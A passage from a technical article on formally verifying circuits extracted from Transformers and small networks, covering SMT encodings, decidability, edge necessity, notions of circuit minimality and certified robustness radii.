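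Recent work has made some of these queries much faster by searching only for solutions, without trying to prove that none exist. *Using GPUs and LLMs Can Be Satisfying for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic Problems* (Brix, Walczak et al., 2026) describes GANRA, a solver that turns a formula into a function measuring how badly an assignment violates it. An equation $p = 0$ contributes the size of $p$, apart from a small tolerance. GANRA uses a GPU to adjust 10,000 random starting assignments to reduce the violation, then checks whether the resulting candidates satisfy the original formula. On one set of polynomial problems, it proved satisfiability for more than five times as many instances as the previous best method, in less than a twentieth of the time.

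If GANRA finds no solution, one may still exist. For circuits, this kind of search could produce counterexamples to equivalence or witnesses for edge necessity, but it could not prove equivalence or robustness. It is also unclear how well the speed would carry over, because the polynomials in that benchmark have at most seven variables and an attention head has far more.

LayerNorm, the standard normalisation step in Transformers, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The square root and the division can both be expressed using products. The constraints $\sigma^2 = v$ and $\sigma \ge 0$ define the standard deviation $\sigma$ from the variance $v$, and $y\sigma = c$ with $\sigma \ne 0$ defines $y = c / \sigma$. LayerNorm can therefore be encoded in nonlinear real arithmetic, though it makes the polynomials more complicated.

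Most Transformers use softmax instead of sparsemax, and softmax is harder to verify in principle. It gives position $i$ the weight $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, and no finite set of polynomial formulas defines the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski asked whether real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable, and the question is still open. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verifying networks with smooth activation functions is equivalent to this question, so an algorithm that solved every such verification problem would also settle Tarski's question.

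That result concerns activation functions, but the softmax in attention brings the same exponentials into a query. A tool can still settle many claims by bounding $e^s$ above and below with simpler curves, as bound-propagation verifiers do, but no known method is guaranteed to give an exact answer every time.

| Part of the Transformer | Arithmetic | Decidable? | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
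| Weighted sums and score comparisons | linear | yes | polynomial |
| ReLU, LeakyReLU, sparsemax | linear with cases | yes | exponential in known methods (NP-complete) |
| Query-key and attention-value products, LayerNorm | nonlinear | yes | doubly exponential with CAD |
| Softmax | nonlinear with exponentials | open question | no bound known |

These categories apply when the input is unknown. For a fixed input, the queries, keys and values are known numbers, so the products are ordinary multiplications.

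### The size of real queries

Somani changed the architecture of the small quote-and-bracket model to keep its queries manageable, and counted the formulas, or assertions, that the solver received. One version uses BandNorm, a piecewise-linear replacement for LayerNorm that Somani designed. For a quote circuit with five edges, this version needed about 113,000 assertions per edge, or roughly 565,000 in total. A version of the same circuit without any normalisation needed about 66,000 per edge, or roughly 330,000 in total.

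Each BandNorm step adds about 50 assertions, so the difference of 47,000 per edge corresponds to about 940 steps, far more than the number of normalisation layers in such a small model. Presumably the encoding repeats each step for many positions and inputs, which would also explain how a tiny model produces hundreds of thousands of formulas.

A third version uses program heads, where a short fixed program chooses which positions to read based on the tokens and their positions, so the head has no queries or keys to multiply. This circuit needed about 31,000 assertions per edge. But Somani had to extract it again after installing the programs, and the new circuit has different edges. Part of the drop from 66,000 could therefore come from the different edges, which makes this comparison weaker than the one between the two five-edge circuits.

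Assertion counts are only a rough guide to difficulty. A solver can often solve thousands of linear equations faster than a few equations containing products of unknowns, so removing the query-key products may matter more than halving the number of assertions. BandNorm also caused a failure unrelated to size, because the verifier could not complete the robustness proof when a disturbance crossed from one of BandNorm's linear pieces to another.

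Somani says that directly encoding extracted circuits is intractable at the scale of GPT-2, because the query-key and attention-value products give nonlinear formulas over vectors with 768 entries. GPT-2 divides these entries among 12 heads, so each head's queries and keys have 64 entries. By a rough count, if one head at the last position of a prompt attends to 20 positions, its scores take $20 \times 64 = 1{,}280$ products of unknowns, and weighting the value vectors takes another 1,280. Complete methods for nonlinear arithmetic can struggle with far fewer such products.

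Even without neural attention, the full encoding was slow. For a GPT-2-scale quote circuit with a program head, building the formulas for one input took about 494 seconds. At that rate, encoding all 1,280 prompts in the declared domain would take more than a week. Somani avoided this by folding the circuit, which means computing everything a fixed input determines before calling the solver.

### Unstable solvers

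Two queries of the same size and kind can also behave very differently. Renaming variables or reordering assertions can turn a quick answer into a timeout or an "unknown", even though the query still means the same thing. Many users of SMT solvers regard this instability as unavoidable, because solvers rely on rules of thumb to choose which case to try next.

Cebeci and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from ordinary engineering problems. They investigated 11 unstable Z3 queries in detail and found a fixable cause for each. Six involved bugs in Z3, two involved unsuitable settings, and three involved features that worked as specified but not as users expected. In three of the bug cases, every reworded version of the query timed out at 60 seconds. After the fixes, Z3 solved them in under a second.

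Cebeci and colleagues took their queries from software verification and bug reports and did not select them systematically. Circuit queries use different formulas and may fail for other reasons. Still, a timeout on a circuit query is weak evidence that the claim itself is hard to settle. It makes sense to try other random seeds, another solver version or a different order of assertions before giving up on the claim.

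### Claims about inputs of any length

All the queries so far have a fixed number of variables, so the input's length must be limited. One might instead want to prove that a circuit closes quotes correctly in texts of any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether an algorithm could settle such claims for encoder-only Transformers, which read a whole input and return one answer. The problem is to decide whether any input makes a given Transformer return 1. This covers searches for counterexamples, because one can build the Transformer to return 1 when the input violates the claim.

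The question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every Transformer. The proof uses tiling puzzles. Each puzzle has a set of tiles and rules for which ones may be neighbours. A solution is a triangle of any size that obeys the rules and has given tiles in its first and last places. No algorithm can tell for every puzzle whether a solution exists.

Sälzer and colleagues write a triangle of tiles as a sequence of tokens, row by row, and construct a four-layer Transformer that checks it. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position in the sequence. In the third layer, attention heads look up the neighbouring tiles, and small ReLU networks test whether they match. The last layer combines these results, and the Transformer returns 1 only if every test passes. An algorithm that could tell whether some input makes such a Transformer return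 1 would therefore solve every tiling puzzle.

This construction needs numbers that grow with the length of the input, because the Transformer has to keep track of positions. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the length. Sälzer and colleagues found two restrictions that make it decidable.

The first is a limit on the input's length. The question is then NP-complete if the size of the problem grows in step with the limit. If the limit is written in binary, the question is NEXPTIME-complete, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can decide it. The difference arises because 20 binary digits are enough to allow inputs of a million tokens.

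The other restriction is to store each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. The Transformer can then distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a long enough input must contain a stretch whose removal doesn't change the answer. The search therefore only has to cover inputs up to a certain length, although this length can be exponential in the size of the Transformer. For Transformers with arbitrary position encodings, the problem remains NEXPTIME-hard even under this restriction.

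The proofs of undecidability and hardness rely on hardmax attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring positions. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the same results hold for softmax. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that softmax Transformers can carry out any computation a computer can if they write out intermediate steps before they answer. No algorithm can therefore decide in general whether some input leads such a Transformer to a given answer. This result doesn't transfer to encoders, because they don't write out intermediate steps. Switching to another architecture may not avoid undecidability either, since *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that the same question is undecidable for state space models.

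These results do not rule out proving a claim about a particular circuit, because they concern methods that must work for every model in a class. Claims over a finite declared domain also remain decidable, at least by checking every input.

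## Whether every edge is needed

A circuit can match its reference program on every input and still contain edges that never affect its decision. The equivalence check doesn't detect these edges, but anyone studying the circuit would look for a purpose they don't have. Edge necessity rules them out by requiring that deleting any edge changes the decision on at least one input, called the witness.

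### Asking a solver for a witness

The solver query for an edge $e$ contains two copies of the circuit that share input variables. One copy omits the term that $e$ contributes. Both copies compute the same values before reaching $e$, so the encoding needs only one set of variables for that part.

A final formula requires the two decisions to differ. In the quote task, let $g(x)$ be the double quote's score minus the single quote's, and let $g_e(x)$ be the same difference after deleting $e$. If a tie counts as a single quote, the query is

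$$\exists x \in D:\quad (g(x) > 0 \land g_e(x) \le 0)\ \lor\ (g(x) \le 0 \land g_e(x) > 0).$$

Whether an edge counts as needed can depend on the rule for ties. Deleting the only edge into the output may leave both scores at zero on every input. Under the rule above, the ablated circuit then always answers "single quote", so every text that needs a double quote is a witness that the edge is needed. If the query instead required a strictly higher score for the other quote, it would have no solution, and the edge would wrongly appear unnecessary.

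A witness from the solver can be checked by running both circuits on that input. If their answers differ, the witness is valid even if the solver or the encoding had a bug. Three inputs, one for each edge, are therefore enough to prove that the 3-edge quote circuit needs every edge, and anyone with the model can check them in six runs.

An "unsatisfiable" answer, which means that $e$ is idle on $D$, offers no such shortcut, because it is a statement about every input.

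Deleting all the idle edges together can still break the circuit. Suppose two edges each add 1 to the score gap when the text needs a double quote and subtract 1 when it needs a single quote. If either edge is deleted, the circuit still gives the right answer because of the other, so both are idle. If both are deleted, the circuit can't distinguish the two kinds of text. The remaining idle edges therefore have to be tested again after each deletion.

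### The same answer from a table of runs

On a listed domain, a loop settles the claim without a solver:

1. Run $C$ on every input and store the decisions.
2. Delete one edge, run the resulting circuit on every input, and compare its decisions with the stored ones.
3. Record each input where they differ as a witness for that edge. If there are none, the edge is idle on $D$.
4. Restore the edge and repeat for the next one.

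This takes $|D| \times (|E| + 1)$ runs, where $|E|$ is the number of edges. The quote circuit needs $128 \times 4 = 512$ runs and the 6-edge bracket circuit needs $128 \times 7 = 896$. The equivalence check has already done 128 of these runs for each circuit, so checking the edges adds only 384 and 768 runs, respectively. Even at a thousand runs per second, both circuits together would take less than two seconds.

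The loop can move on to the next edge as soon as it finds a witness, but letting it finish gives a complete table, which shows how many inputs each edge matters for. A researcher would probably want to look more closely at an edge with a single witness. A solver returns one witness at a time, so counting them means excluding each one found and running the solver again.

Enumeration is enough to find edge witnesses on a listed domain, because the task only requires comparing decisions on listed prompts. Somani's July revision checks edge necessity this way at GPT-2 scale. It computes each ablated circuit's scores for every prompt and records the disagreements, with no solver search. The calculation is still enumeration, though it uses exact fractions to guard against rounding errors when two scores are very close. Yet the revision still presents edge witnesses as something that SMT adds to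 enumeration. It says that enumeration is enough to compare decisions on 1,280 listed prompts, then names edge witnesses among the further benefits of the verification framework.

### When a solver does help

When the domain is too large to list, a solver becomes more attractive, but it is often still unnecessary. One input where deleting an edge changes the decision is enough to prove that the edge is needed, and random sampling may find such an input quickly. If deleting an edge changes the decision on 1% of inputs, a random sample of 1,000 misses all of them with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. However, sampling cannot prove that deleting an edge leaves the decision unchanged on every input.

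Sampling is much less useful for an edge that rarely matters. In 5-digit addition, a carry runs through all five digits in about 0.0045% of questions. Exposing an edge that matters only for those carries would take about 22,000 random questions on average. If no sampled question shows that the edge matters, the edge may be idle or the sample may be too small. A solver can settle which if the query is tractable.

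A solver is also useful when the deleted edge's value can be replaced by any value in a range. Zero ablation tests only one replacement, zero, and the result can be misleading. Suppose an edge adds 2 to the score gap on every text, while the rest of the circuit contributes −1 when the right answer is a double quote and −3 when it is a single quote.

| Right answer | Rest of circuit | With the edge (+2) | Edge set to 0 | Edge set to $v$ |
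|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double quote | −1 | +1, correct | −1, wrong | $v - 1$ |
| Single quote | −3 | −1, correct | −3, correct | $v - 3$ |

The edge is necessary under zero ablation, because setting it to zero changes the circuit's answer on every double-quote text. But the edge carries the value 2 on every text, so it supplies a constant offset that the circuit needs and no information about which quote to use. Replacing it with its average, which is also 2, or with any other constant between 1 and 3 would leave the circuit's choice of quote unchanged.

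To rule this out, one could make the stricter claim that no constant in some range $V$ can take the edge's place:

$$\forall v \in V\;\; \exists x \in D:\quad d(C,x) \ne d(C_{e:=v},\,x),$$

where $C_{e:=v}$ is the circuit with the edge's contribution fixed at $v$. A violation is a single $v$ that preserves the decision on every input. Since $D$ is a finite list, the requirement "on every input" expands into 128 conditions on $v$, and the solver looks for a value that meets them all. In the example it could return $v = 2$.

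Real edges carry vectors, so $v$ may have hundreds of continuous coordinates, which no list of test values could cover. The conditions are linear if the edge leads straight to the output scores and piecewise linear if it leads through ReLUs. An SMT solver can check this version of edge necessity and enumeration can't, though Somani checks a different claim.

### What necessity adds to equivalence

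Suppose a circuit matches the reference program $P$ on all of $D$, and each edge has a witness. Take an edge $e$ with witness $x_e$. Then

$$d(C \setminus e,\, x_e) \ne d(C,x_e) = P(x_e),$$

so the circuit without $e$ gets $x_e$ wrong. This holds for every edge, which means that no single edge can go without breaking equivalence.

Conversely, if deleting $e$ breaks equivalence, then $C \setminus e$ disagrees with $P$ on some input. The original circuit agrees with $P$ on that input, so the input is a witness. An equivalent circuit therefore satisfies edge necessity exactly when every deletion of a single edge causes an error.

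If a circuit makes mistakes, an edge can pass the necessity test without being useful. For example, a circuit could be right on 127 inputs and wrong on one, with an edge whose only effect is to cause that mistake. Deleting the edge would correct the mistake, but the edge still passes because deleting it changes a decision. The witness proves that the edge has an effect, but the equivalence result is needed to show that the effect is useful.

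The check is redundant when the edges form a single chain from the input to the output. Deleting one or more edges then leaves scores that no longer depend on the text, so the circuit gives the same answer to every prompt and is wrong for one kind of quote. A chain that passes the equivalence check therefore needs all its edges. Somani's GPT-2-scale quote circuit is such a chain, which explains why each of its three edges has 640 witnesses, half of the 1,280 prompts.

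In a circuit with several parallel paths, deleting any single edge may cause an error while deleting some pair of edges doesn't, because the two errors cancel. There may also be a smaller circuit made of different edges. The check can't reveal a backup route elsewhere in the network either, because it sets everything outside the circuit to zero. Somani found such a route by other means at GPT-2 scale. He accordingly says that edge necessity is not "global circuit minimality".

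### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues use a small logical network to separate several meanings of "minimal". It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2,\qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\qquad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\qquad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. The output is the XOR of all six components. Since XORing a value with itself gives 0, $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$. That leaves $v_1$, so the network computes $x_2$. Each component has one edge to the output, and removing a component has the same effect as zero-ablating its edge.

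The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ also computes $x_2$, so it matches the network on all four inputs. Removing $v_1$ makes the output always 0, which is wrong whenever $x_2 = 1$. Removing only $v_2$ or only $v_3$ makes the output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is wrong whenever $x_1 = 1$. The circuit therefore passes both equivalence and edge necessity. But $v_2$ and $v_3$ can be removed together, because $v_1$ alone computes $x_2$.

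Hadad and colleagues define four notions of minimality, from weakest to strongest. All four require the circuit to be faithful, meaning that it passes the researcher's chosen test. In this example, the circuit passes if its output equals the network's on every input.

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal breaks faithfulness.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any one component breaks it.
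- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of one or more components breaks it.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any faithful circuit.

For an equivalent circuit, edge necessity is local minimality with edges as the components.

The network is small enough to check every possible circuit. Its six components have $2^6 = 64$ subsets, so testing each subset on all four inputs takes 256 runs. The results are also easy to work out by hand, and they show how much the definitions differ.

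| Property | Circuits that have it, out of 64 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 16 | all six components |
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | $\{v_1, v_6\}$ |
| Locally minimal | 8 | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | $\{v_1\}$ |

Every faithful circuit here is quasi-minimal, including the complete network. Hadad and colleagues give $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. By their definition it is also locally minimal, because after removing any one of the five, the rest no longer cancel. The two notions differ in this network only because of the useless $v_6$, since a circuit that contains it can be quasi-minimal but never locally minimal.

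The gap between local and cardinal minimality can be arbitrarily large. Hadad and colleagues also describe a ReLU network that returns its input $x$, for $x$ between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron passes $x$ along, and the others come in pairs, where one neuron adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ to the output and the other subtracts it. Removing any single neuron changes the output, so with 50 such pairs, all 101 hidden neurons pass the single-removal test, although one would be enough.

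These examples are artificial, but trained networks can also contain components that partly cancel each other. Even if every edge in a circuit is necessary, a smaller circuit may be able to produce the same behaviour.

### Testing every subcircuit

Trying every subset of edges finds all the faithful circuits and shows which are smallest. The number of checks is the number of subsets times the number of inputs. The full search can be feasible for networks trained on two-input logic gates. The table assumes two hidden layers of equal width and one output, and counts every set of edges as a candidate.

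| Neurons per hidden layer | Edges | Sets of edges | Runs on four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 18 | 262,144 | about 1 million |
| 4 | 28 | about 268 million | about 1.1 billion |

Going from two neurons per layer to four multiplies the work by about 260,000. Each extra edge doubles the number of candidate circuits, while each extra input adds only one run per candidate, so enumeration is much more practical for checking a given circuit than for finding the best one.

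Exhaustive searches of tiny networks also show that the best circuit may not be unique. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that many different subcircuits can reproduce the behaviour of the same small network exactly. Several can also tie for smallest. For example, a network that XORs three copies of $x_2$ computes $x_2$, and each copy is a faithful circuit with one component. All three circuits are cardinally minimal, and equivalence checks can't distinguish them because all three give the same output on every input.

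### Removing components one at a time

Nobody can test every subset of a larger network, so researchers usually use greedy removal, which takes only $n$ faithfulness tests for $n$ components.

A single pass through the components can leave an unnecessary one in the circuit. Suppose the rest of a circuit contributes a score gap of +1 in favour of the right answer, component $p$ adds 2, and component $q$ subtracts 2. If the procedure tests $p$ first, it keeps $p$, because removing it would give a gap of −1 and a wrong answer. It then removes $q$, which raises the gap to +3. Removing $p$ would now leave a gap of +1 and the right answer, but a single pass doesn't test $p$ again.

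An edge-necessity check on the finished circuit would catch this, because $p$ no longer has a witness. Hadad and colleagues' exhaustive version of the procedure avoids the problem by repeating the pass until nothing more can be removed. The result is always locally minimal, but the procedure takes on the order of $n^2$ tests in the worst case.

Repeated passes don't help with cancelling pairs. In the XOR network, $v_6$ is the only component that can be removed individually, whatever order the procedure uses. The procedure ends with $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$, which is five times the size of the smallest circuit.

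A binary search needs far fewer tests but guarantees less. Hadad and colleagues take it from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, who introduced quasi-minimality. The search puts the components in a fixed order and tries removing the first half of the list. If the remaining circuit is faithful, it tries removing more; if not, it tries removing less. It ends with a faithful circuit that would no longer be faithful if the next component on the list were also removed. Having one such component makes the circuit quasi-minimal.

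For 34 components, the binary search needs about 6 tests, a single greedy pass needs 34, and repeated passes could need up to 595. The result of the binary search depends heavily on the order of the components. In the XOR network, starting from $v_1$, it can't remove anything and returns all six components. Starting from $v_6$, it removes $v_6$, $v_5$ and $v_4$ together and returns $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$. This set is smaller than any the greedy procedure can reach, because removing several components at once happens to remove a whole cancelling pair.

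### When greedy removal is enough

The greedy procedure reaches a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The test is not monotonic for the XOR network with zero ablation, since $\{v_1\}$ is faithful but $\{v_1, v_2\}$ isn't.

If faithfulness is monotone, one pass of greedy removal returns a circuit $C$ that contains no smaller faithful circuit. Suppose it did contain one, $C'$. Then some component $c$ is in $C$ but not in $C'$. When the procedure tested $c$, the current circuit still contained all of $C$, so removing $c$ would have left a circuit that contained all of $C'$. By monotonicity, that circuit would have been faithful, so the procedure would have removed $c$, which contradicts the fact that $c$ is in $C$.

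Zero ablation does not guarantee monotonicity in general, so Hadad and colleagues look for a test that does. Their test requires the circuit to work for every input in a range, and for every value that the components outside the circuit can take on inputs from a range at least as large. Adding a component to the circuit then fixes that component at its true value for the current input. The circuit already worked with that value, so it should still work.

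This reasoning also requires a condition that Hadad and colleagues call closure under concatenation. If one component can take some value on one input, and another component can take some value on a different input, a single input must produce both values. The XOR network shows what can go wrong without this condition when the components outside the circuit all take their values from one other input. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ is faithful because the remaining five components still cancel. Adding $v_2$ makes the circuit unfaithful, since $v_2$ then follows the current input while $v_3$ follows the other one.

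Letting each component outside the circuit take its value from a different input restores monotonicity. But then $v_2$ and $v_3$ can disagree even when both are outside the circuit, so $\{v_1\}$ also fails. Only circuits containing all of $v_1$ to $v_5$ pass. Greedy removal now finds the smallest faithful circuit, but only because the stricter test has raised that circuit's size from one component to five.

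So a claim that a circuit is minimal depends on the test as much as on the search. The smallest circuit is $\{v_1\}$ when the rest of the network is switched off, but $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ when the rest can take any combination of its usual values.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Subset-minimal circuits can still differ in size. Suppose a network has four components and closes quotes correctly if it contains $a$, together with either $c$ alone or both $b$ and $d$. This condition is monotonic. Greedy removal ends with $\{a, b, d\}$ if it tests $c$ first, and with $\{a, c\}$ if it tests $b$ first. Neither circuit contains a smaller faithful one.

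Hadad and colleagues find the smallest circuit using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network makes it unfaithful. In the example, $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{c, d\}$ are blocking sets. With a monotonic test, every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set. If a faithful circuit included none from some blocking set, the network left after removing that set would still contain the circuit and would therefore be faithful too, which contradicts the definition.

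A collection that includes something from every set on a list is called a hitting set. The smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets is therefore a smallest faithful circuit. The algorithm builds the list gradually:

1. It removes each component alone. Only removing $a$ breaks the network, so the smallest hitting set is $\{a\}$. This isn't faithful as a circuit, so the search continues.
2. It removes pairs, skipping those that contain $a$ because they are certain to break the network. Removing $\{b, c\}$ or $\{c, d\}$ breaks it, and removing $\{b, d\}$ doesn't.
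3. The smallest hitting set for $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{c, d\}$ is $\{a, c\}$. This is faithful, so it is the smallest possible circuit.

This takes nine faithfulness tests, while trying every subset would take 16. If the search stops early, the size of the latest hitting set is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, because a faithful circuit has to hit all the blocking sets found so far. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-complete, but solvers for optimisation problems in logic often do it quickly. Hadad and colleagues use one of these solvers to propose a circuit, then test it with a neural network verifier.

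Hadad and colleagues tried the method on 50 images with a network of 34 neurons that recognises handwritten digits. The network has about 17 billion subsets of neurons, but they considered removing only sets of up to three, of which there are 6,579. They gave each verifier query 30 seconds and ran 14 queries in parallel. No circuit was smaller than its lower bound. In some runs greedy removal reached the bound, which would prove that its circuit was as small as possible. In others the hitting set itself passed the test. Binary search was fastest but found larger circuits than greedy removal, and the hitting-set method was slowest.

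Those bounds depend on the test being monotonic. Hadad and colleagues chose a patching range that contains the input range, but they don't report checking closure under concatenation. The digit network probably doesn't satisfy closure exactly, because neurons that read the same pixels tend to change together. The lower bound could also be too high if the algorithm counted a set as blocking when its query timed out.

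The test may also accept circuits that leave out much of the mechanism. Components outside the circuit took their values from images almost identical to the original, so they still carried a lot of information about the digit. In one run, the method returned an empty circuit because the test passed with every component patched. Hadad and colleagues excluded this run from the results. A small circuit found this way is enough to keep the output stable under small changes, but it may not be enough to recognise the digit when the rest of the network is off.

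### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Checking one circuit for equivalence means asking whether some input violates the claim. Asking whether any equivalent circuit with at most $k$ edges exists adds another layer:

$$\exists C,\ |C| \le k\;\; \forall x \in D:\quad d(C,x) = P(x).$$

Finding a circuit means choosing a set of edges that works on every input. An ordinary satisfiability query can search for a circuit or for a counterexample, but not for a circuit that has no counterexample. For a finite list of inputs, one can write out the condition for each input and make the choice of edges the only unknown. Over a domain too large to list, one has to alternate between proposing circuits and verifying them. As far as anyone knows, problems of this form can be harder than the NP-complete problems in ordinary ReLU verification. Hadad and colleagues cite Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham among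 results showing that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute.

The question may still be answerable for a particular circuit, especially a very small one. Showing that no circuit with fewer than three edges could do a job only requires testing the circuits with one or two. In a GPT-2-sized network with 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, 156 of these circuits carry information from the embedding to the scores through a single head or MLP layer. Another 157 use the direct edge from the embedding to the scores, either alone or with a constant contribution from one head or MLP layer. Testing all 313 circuits on a list of 1,280 prompts takes about 400,000 runs.

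## Decisions under continuous perturbation

Final-residual robustness is a claim about every disturbance $\eta$ up to a given size. Tests alone can't prove it, because the score gap could fall below zero between two tested points.

Tests can help prove the claim if we also know how fast the gap can change. Suppose $\eta$ is a single number, the gap changes by at most 3 per unit of $\eta$, and the tested points are 0.01 apart. Every disturbance is then within 0.005 of a tested one, so its gap is within 0.015 of a tested gap. If all the tested gaps are above 0.015, the claim holds for every disturbance. But a GPT-2-sized residual has 768 coordinates, and testing every combination of just two values per coordinate would take $2^{768}$ runs, or about $10^{231}$.

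A practical proof therefore has to use the structure of the computation between the perturbation and the decision. If that computation is a single linear layer, there is an exact formula.

### When only a linear layer follows

In a model with no final normalisation, the score of token $t$ is a weighted sum of the final residual's coordinates plus a constant:

$$\ell_t(r) = u_t \cdot r + b_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the token's output vector. Let $y$ be the circuit's decision on input $x$ and $t$ another candidate. The margin $m_{y,t}(x) = \ell_y(r(x)) - \ell_t(r(x))$ is how far $y$ is ahead. If we write $w = u_y - u_t$, a disturbance $\eta$ changes the margin to

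$$m_{y,t}(x) + w_1\eta_1 + w_2\eta_2 + \dots + w_n\eta_n.$$

Each coordinate of $\eta$ appears in its own term and can take any value from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, so we can find the worst value for each one separately. If $w_i$ is positive, the margin falls most when $\eta_i = -\varepsilon$. If $w_i$ is negative, it falls most when $\eta_i = \varepsilon$. Either way the loss is $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and the total loss is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $w$, known as its L1 norm and written $\|w\|_1$. The decision is therefore robust exactly when

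$$m_{y,t}(x) > \varepsilon\,\|u_y - u_t\|_1 \quad \text{for every } t \ne y.$$

If the inequality fails for some $t$, the disturbance we have just constructed is a counterexample, because it makes $t$ tie with $y$ or overtake it. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the certified radius, below which no disturbance can change the decision:

$$\rho(x) = \min_{t \ne y} \frac{m_{y,t}(x)}{\|u_y - u_t\|_1}.$$

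If a competitor has the same output vector as $y$ and a lower score, no perturbation can make their scores equal, so the competitor's radius counts as infinite.

For example, take two candidates with output vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, no constants, and a final residual of $(0.9, 0.5)$. The scores are 0.9 and 0.5, so the margin is 0.4. The output vectors differ by $(1, -1)$, which has an L1 norm of 2, so the radius is $0.4 / 2 = 0.2$. The worst disturbance of that size lowers the first coordinate by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2, which gives a tie at $(0.7, 0.7)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst case is $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the first candidate still wins by 0.2.

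With two candidate tokens, the check takes one division per prompt and gives the answer for every $\varepsilon$ at once, without a solver search. A solver query would give a yes or no for only one chosen $\varepsilon$. Somani uses this formula in the July revision, including for the radii of the GPT-2-scale circuit. A continuous variable is therefore not enough reason to use an SMT solver.

Random testing can make a fragile decision look robust, even in this simple setting. Suppose $w$ has 768 entries, each 1 or −1, the margin is 2, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The worst disturbance lowers the margin by 7.68, more than enough to flip the decision. But if we draw each coordinate of $\eta$ uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01, most of the changes cancel out, and the total change has a standard deviation of only 0.16. A drop of 2 would be more than twelve standard deviations from the mean, so even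 billions of random disturbances would almost certainly all leave the decision unchanged.

### A normalisation step before the output

The formula does not apply directly if a normalisation step comes between the final residual and the scores. Somani's original small models have such a step, BandNorm, which subtracts the mean from the residual, limits the total size of the positive and the negative entries separately, and recombines them. Its output is piecewise linear in the residual, with different coefficients in each of many regions.

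If every allowed disturbance keeps the residual inside one region, the same test works with that region's coefficients. Somani's verifier therefore finds the region, or branch, that contains the undisturbed residual and checks whether every allowed disturbance keeps the residual there. If any disturbance moves it across a boundary, the verifier returns "unknown".

The original model's circuits passed this test, but when Somani trained the model again with the same intended architecture, the verifier returned "unknown" for both tasks, first at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and again at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. In each task, 64 of the 128 inputs were close enough to a boundary for disturbances to cross it, but Somani found no disturbance that changed a decision.

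An "unknown" result is not a counterexample, because the decision may still be safe. Suppose the score gap is $0.4 + 2\eta$ when $\eta \ge 0$ and $0.4 + 5\eta$ when $\eta < 0$. The two formulas agree at zero, so the gap doesn't jump there. For disturbances of size up to 0.01, the gap never falls below 0.35 and the decision is safe. A verifier given only the formula for $\eta \ge 0$ can't establish this, because the gap could fall much faster when $\eta < 0$.

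One remedy would be to split the disturbances at the boundary and check each part, as a solver does for the two ReLUs in $h(x)$, but this could produce many parts when many coordinates are near boundaries. Somani instead trained a version without normalisation, which passed on both tasks at every tested disturbance size (0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01). These proofs are about a different model, so they don't settle whether the retrained BandNorm model is robust.

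Standard LayerNorm has no regions, but it divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$ that changes with the disturbance. The margin has the form $L(r)/\sigma + \kappa$, where $L$ is linear and $\kappa$ is a constant from the biases. If $\kappa$ is zero, the division can't change which candidate wins, and the exact test still works on $L$. Otherwise a change in $\sigma$ can affect the decision, so the calculation has to account for it.

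### Disturbances that pass through nonlinear layers

A disturbance can also enter much earlier, for example in the pixels of an image, and pass through many ReLUs before it reaches the scores. The worst disturbance may then not be at a corner of the allowed range, just as the function $h(x)$ passed at both ends of its interval but failed in the middle.

Hadad and colleagues check claims of this kind for circuits in image networks. They ask whether the circuit's score stays close to the full network's score, which is a different question from whether the decision stays the same. Let $f_G(z)$ be the score that the full network gives to the correct class on image $z$, and $f_C(z)$ the score that the circuit gives it. A circuit is input-robust if

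$$\forall z \in Z:\quad |f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta,$$

where $Z$ contains every image whose pixels are all within $\varepsilon$ of those in one of a few given images. The components outside the circuit have fixed values, which are zero in the experiments.

Most verifiers accept one network at a time, but this claim involves two. Hadad and colleagues solve this with a "siamese" encoding, which combines the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. Both halves receive the same image, and the combined network outputs both sets of scores. The verifier then looks for an image on which the two scores for the correct class differ by more than $\delta$.

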